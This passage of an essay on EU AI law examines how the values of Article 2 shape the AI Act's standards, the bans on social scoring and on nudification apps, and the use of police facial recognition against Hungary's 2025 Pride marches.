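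Ho-Dac, a volunteer expert on the French standardisation commission for AI, thinks standards should reflect fundamental rights and could help engineers understand them. But she found that neither the draft Act nor the Commission's draft request to the standards organisations explained how to do this.

A standard for the recruitment software could try to take equality seriously in different ways, and Article 2 does not specify which to use. The standard could require the software to shortlist equal shares of male and female applicants, or to be equally accurate for both groups. These two requirements can conflict if the groups differ in their qualifications. The standard could also just require the company to measure and document any differences.

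It therefore matters who writes the standards. A complainant alleged to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, that "a few large companies" dominate the work on AI standards, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. But the Commission must approve a standard before it has legal effect, and member states and Parliament can object to one that falls short of the law.

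Companies may also ignore the standards and explain how they meet the requirements by other means, in which case they make the choices themselves. Hogan and Lasek-Markey conclude that the enforcement of fundamental rights will be "largely subject to self-regulation" by the companies and organisations that supply and use AI. This is a large concession, because a court can read the Act in the light of Article 2 only once someone has brought a case.

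The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the rules on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislature explained that standards, other guidance and the national authorities were not ready on time, and that keeping the original timetable would have made compliance too costly. The articles had been public for two years by then, and the values for much longer, but the legislature did not think companies could comply using those alone.

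### Social scoring

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. It is a good test of how far the values determine the rules, because the EU institutions appealed to much the same values but proposed different bans. The Commission's 2021 draft would have banned only scoring by public authorities or on their behalf. Parliament removed this restriction in 2023, and the final Act also covers private companies.

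Dignity and equality give some support to the wider ban, since someone who cannot rent a flat because of a low score is no better off if the landlord is a company rather than the council. An argument for the narrower ban is that people can usually find another landlord but not another government. The Commission justified its draft with the same list of values now in recital 28, so it evidently did not think they required a ban on private scoring.

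The final ban also has conditions. As recital 31 of the Act explains, it applies if the score leads to one of two kinds of bad treatment:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated
- treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the gravity of the person's behaviour.

The ban on social scoring does not cover lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. It would probably not stop a bank from refusing someone a loan because of missed repayments, but it would probably stop a council from refusing a child a nursery place because the parents had unpaid parking fines.

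This distinction is hard to derive from dignity, because a person may feel just as reduced to a number by the bank as by the council. It does not follow from equality either, because the council could deduct the same number of points from everyone with a parking fine. The condition about unrelated contexts is closer to a rule of data protection law, under which an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law.

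The values may well rule out a government score that follows citizens into every part of their lives, but neither the Commission nor Parliament had proposed to allow one. The values gave no definite guidance on the versions that the two institutions did propose. Recital 31 states only that social scoring "may violate" dignity and non-discrimination. Even the conditions needed further explanation, and in February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to apply the Act's bans.

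### "Nudification" apps

Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude or sexual images. The Act did not ban them in 2024. The Commission proposed the Omnibus to simplify the Act, and Parliament and the Council added a ban during negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. In a statement on the deal in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a negotiator for Parliament called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate and mentioned systems that compromise human dignity. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, together with a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

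The Omnibus describes intimate images made without consent as sexual violence and abuse, particularly against women. Its recitals list harm to the victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life, and say that AI enables such abuse "at scale". They refer to "certain Union values" only when describing the existing bans. To justify the new bans, the legislature cited eight articles of the Charter, beginning with Article 1 on human dignity, and argued that the limits on free expression and business were proportionate. The only legal basis is Article 114, which gives the EU power to improve the internal market.

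Dignity and equality were already part of EU law in 2024, and the technology had existed since at least 2019, when an app called DeepNude caused a scandal. The legislature says circumstances had changed, pointing to the "widespread use" of such systems since it adopted the Act. It also wanted to make clear to companies what they had to do.

The 2024 Act already required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, although a label does little for someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of them. In the same year, the EU adopted Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, which obliges member states to make it a crime to publish manipulated sexual images of a person without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive applies to the person who publishes the image, while the new ban also covers the company that supplies the app.

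The values may still have given guidance in 2024, since a legislature can overlook what a value requires. It is hard to read dignity as permitting an app made for undressing people without their consent. The values are much less clear about general-purpose image generators, which people can misuse in the same way.

Under the amended Article 5, a company may not supply a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also may not supply a general-purpose system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes to the system and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. According to the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Users break the law only if they use a system to make such images.

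The ban covers only realistic images. A crude sexual cartoon of a named schoolgirl could humiliate her badly, but the legislature left out cartoonish depictions. It cited the restriction to realistic images as one reason the ban was a proportionate limit on free expression.

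## Facial recognition at Hungarian Pride marches

Real-time remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, as events happen, by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database. Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using it in publicly accessible places, such as streets and railway stations. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It has three exceptions, each limited to what is strictly necessary:

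- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, such as murder or rape, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years in prison.

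The police cannot rely on an exception unless their country has passed a law allowing it, and a country may allow less than the Act does. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if it is refused.

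### The dispute over a full ban

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban real-time identification in public places without exception. It also wanted to ban most retrospective identification, in which the police search recorded footage. The member states' governments wanted exceptions for the police, and the compromise of December 2023 kept these exceptions, with more safeguards.

Parliament argued that facial recognition systems create a feeling of constant surveillance, give their operators uncontrollable power and discourage people from exercising rights at the core of the rule of law, such as freedom of assembly. The governments argued that public security could outweigh these risks in serious cases. Security is not among the Article 2 values, but using these systems to find a girl abducted by traffickers also protects her dignity and freedom, which are. People who accept all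 six values can therefore support either a full ban or a ban with narrow exceptions. The final recital 32 keeps Parliament's warnings about constant surveillance and freedom of assembly, but not its reference to the rule of law.

### The 2025 amendments

On 18 March 2025, about six weeks after the EU ban took effect, the Hungarian parliament passed a law that effectively banned Pride marches. It did so in a single day, without public consultation. The law prohibited assemblies that breach the 2021 restrictions on showing homosexuality or gender reassignment to minors. A constitutional amendment in April 2025 gave children's right to protection and moral development priority over every other fundamental right except the right to life. The Court of Justice condemned the 2021 restrictions in *Commission v Hungary* a year after the assembly law passed.

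Anyone who attended a banned march committed a petty offence and risked a fine of up to €500. *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) describes the penalties in detail. Three Hungarian human rights groups, Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, wrote it for the United Nations. The state could collect an unpaid fine as a tax after 30 days, even during an appeal. Organisers faced up to a year in prison, as did anyone who covered their face at a demonstration, even a lawful one.

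Hungary had allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations since 2015, and since 2024 for petty offences punishable by imprisonment. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* notes that the 2025 law extended its use to all petty offences, even jaywalking. Attending a banned march is punishable only by a fine, so the police could not have used facial recognition for that offence under the old rules.

The police start with a still image, which may come from the video they routinely record at demonstrations. Software turns the face into a biometric template, a digital description of its features. It compares the template with a national register built from sources such as identity card, passport and driving licence photographs, and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of the five may be the suspect.

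### Budapest and Pécs

The police banned several smaller events in May and June 2025 because they considered the events successors to earlier Pride marches. *Hungary's Pride ban* (De Groot, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, twice told the police to reconsider for lack of proof but upheld a ban on 20 June. The mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, had meanwhile announced that the city would hold Pride as a municipal event to take it outside the assembly law, but the police banned that too.

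Hundreds of thousands of people marched on 28 June regardless. The organisers estimated the turnout at 350,000 to 400,000, ten times that of the year before, according to Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026). The authorities announced that they would not open petty offence proceedings against participants, but the police investigated the mayor.

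The march in Pécs, a city in the south, had no such arrangement with the city council, so it counted as an assembly. Campaigners regard it as the first event to fall fully under the new rules. The police banned it and the Kúria upheld the ban. According to *Civil Society Calls on Commission to Act* (2025), a letter from four European and Hungarian rights groups, one of the authorities' reasons was that the pink triangle, a symbol that commemorates gay victims of the Holocaust, "advertises homosexuality". The march took place on 4 October anyway. The police questioned its organiser as a criminal suspect and recommended that prosecutors press charges.

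It is not known whether the police used facial recognition at either march. Hungarian law allows automatic comparison only during formal proceedings or an identity check, so the announcement about participants makes mass use in Budapest unlikely. The police could still have checked individuals there, and the authorities are not known to have made a similar promise in Pécs. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the police, two ministries and other bodies about the system between March and July 2025. These bodies refused to disclose even the software's name, accuracy or speed, and the police said they kept no figures on wrongful identifications.

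Campaigners argue that even the possibility of being scanned deters people from demonstrating. Budapest had a record turnout despite this threat, but a Pride spokesperson told Vatai (2026), in *Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre*, that many people came mainly to protest against the government. The marchers also had city hall's support. The threat may be a stronger deterrent for someone in a smaller town who has not told their employer or family that they are gay.

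### The complaints and the Commission

In May 2025, twenty member states declared that the Hungarian measures were contrary to the values in Article 2, and urged the Commission to use its rule-of-law powers if Hungary did not revise them. Before the Budapest march, nearly 50 groups asked the Commission to act, according to EDRi's letter *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025). In September, before the Pécs march, the four groups behind the letter called for an infringement action and for interim measures, which would have suspended the Hungarian rules until the Court decided the case.

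Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on Hungary to let the Budapest march go ahead without penalties. A Commission spokesperson said the answer on facial recognition would depend on whether the police used it in real time or retrospectively, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped create the AI Act, thought the law appeared to allow real-time surveillance, which the Act clearly prohibits. De Groot reports that the Commission, too, condemned the law as a violation of the Act, a stronger position than the spokesperson's.

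The Commission does not appear to have opened an infringement action over facial recognition. In October 2025 Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law accused the EU of signalling "through its silence" that governments could ignore essential safeguards. TrueQueer, a small website, later quoted the Commission as still "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities", but there is no firmer confirmation.

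### After the change of government

Viktor Orbán, the prime minister behind these laws, lost the election of April 2026 to Péter Magyar. In June prosecutors dropped the charges over the Budapest and Pécs marches, as Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026) reports. The police found no reason to ban that month's Budapest Pride, although the law had not changed. According to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), Magyar said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the same rules and that the government would amend them if civil society groups thought it necessary. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union thought it was, and told Vatai that the assembly law could still provide grounds for harassing marchers.

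On 13 October 2026 parliament removed the 2021 restrictions on gay and transgender content. The new wording protects minors from content that could "seriously impair" their development, as quoted in Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). The assembly law used the child protection law to define which marches it banned, so this change may have removed most of the Pride ban's substance. But Human Rights Watch warned that restrictions used to ban Pride remain, according to Federalna's *Mađarski parlament usvojio izmjene zakona o zaštiti djece* (2026).

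The facial recognition rule covers every petty offence, regardless of a march's subject, so it does not depend on the child protection law. Kárpáti's *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* reports that the laws permitting biometric surveillance were still in force in June, and neither Meduza nor Federalna mentions a change to them in October. Hungarian police therefore still seem to be allowed to check a jaywalker's face against the national register.

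### Real-time or retrospective?

The AI Act counts identification as real-time if the system captures biometric data, compares it and identifies the person without significant delay. Identification after a short delay still falls under the ban, because otherwise the police could avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues apply this definition to Hungary in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*. They cite the Commission's guidelines, under which identification is real-time unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left the scene. Hungarian police can open petty offence proceedings on the spot and, as the campaigners understand it, connect directly to the database, so they could identify a marcher within moments.

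The ban covers only law enforcement, and the Hungarian government might argue that petty offences are not crimes. The campaigners answer that the Court of Justice considers an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label, and that Hungarian data protection law treats these proceedings as law enforcement. They also find that none of the exceptions applies, because attending a march is not one of the listed crimes and the general aim of protecting children is not an exception.

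The Hungarian government does not seem to have answered this argument publicly. It would not help much to point out that the software analyses single still images and that an officer makes the final choice, since the definition depends on how quickly a person is identified. A better reply would be that the Act bans a particular use of the technology, while Hungarian law also permits slower uses. The campaigners based their account on the text of the legislation and had asked the police to confirm it. Their argument is persuasive for identifications made during a march, but they could not show that any had taken place.

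If a police officer photographs a woman at a banned march and uses facial recognition to identify her five minutes later, while she is still marching, that is real-time identification, which the AI Act forbids. The ban does not apply if the officer waits until Monday to run the same photograph through the database. She receives the same fine in both cases, and the prospect of it might have kept her at home.

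The Act classifies retrospective identification as high-risk. Police will generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, and will not be allowed to search footage indiscriminately. But these rules did not apply in 2025, and the Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027.

### What the Charter and Article 2 add

The Charter rights to private life and data protection also apply to the Monday search. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, held that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's right to private life by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him over a minor offence. EU judges must give the matching Charter right at least the same protection. The EU's data protection directive for the police also allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, which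 is hard to show when the offence carries a fine of at most €500.

In one of the 2025 cases, the Kúria considered the ban on an assembly a purely internal matter, outside EU law and therefore outside the Charter. That reasoning does not apply to facial recognition, because the AI Act and the police directive both regulate it. A court reviewing a facial recognition scan could therefore also consider whether the scan discourages people from exercising their Charter right to assemble, even if the court accepted the Kúria's view of the ban.

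In its *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee infers from the April judgment that restrictions on LGBTQI gatherings are also unacceptable. The inference is reasonable because the assembly law took its prohibition from the provisions the Court condemned. Simon and colleagues also invoke Article 2, but only in one sentence about dignity, freedom and equality. They base their detailed argument on the AI Act and the Charter.

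No court has decided whether a use of AI can breach Article 2, so any answer is an inference from *Commission v Hungary*, which requires a manifest and particularly serious breach. If an officer at a lawful demonstration scanned the face of a man who had dropped litter and identified him on the spot, the scan would violate the AI Act and probably the Charter, but it would almost certainly not breach Article 2. It would be one officer's treatment of one man, and even several Charter violations would not be enough in themselves.

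A government would probably pass the threshold if it banned all gatherings of gay and transgender people, installed cameras wherever they usually meet, and fined everyone the facial recognition software identified. Like the 2021 law, this would be a coordinated set of measures that stigmatise people for who they are and push them out of public life. Dignity, equality and human rights would all be at stake, as they were in April 2026.

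In this second case, however, the likely breach of Article 2 comes mainly from the discrimination. The policy would probably still breach Article 2 if the police wrote down the marchers' names by hand, although it would reach fewer people. A government that scanned faces at every demonstration, whatever its cause, would be harder to judge, because the Court could not rely on unequal treatment and would probably have to turn to the less developed values of freedom or democracy. Hungary's 2025 law combined a ban aimed at a minority with a facial recognition rule that applied to everyone. The Article 2 argument is therefore much stronger against the ban, or against the two together, than against the facial recognition rule alone.
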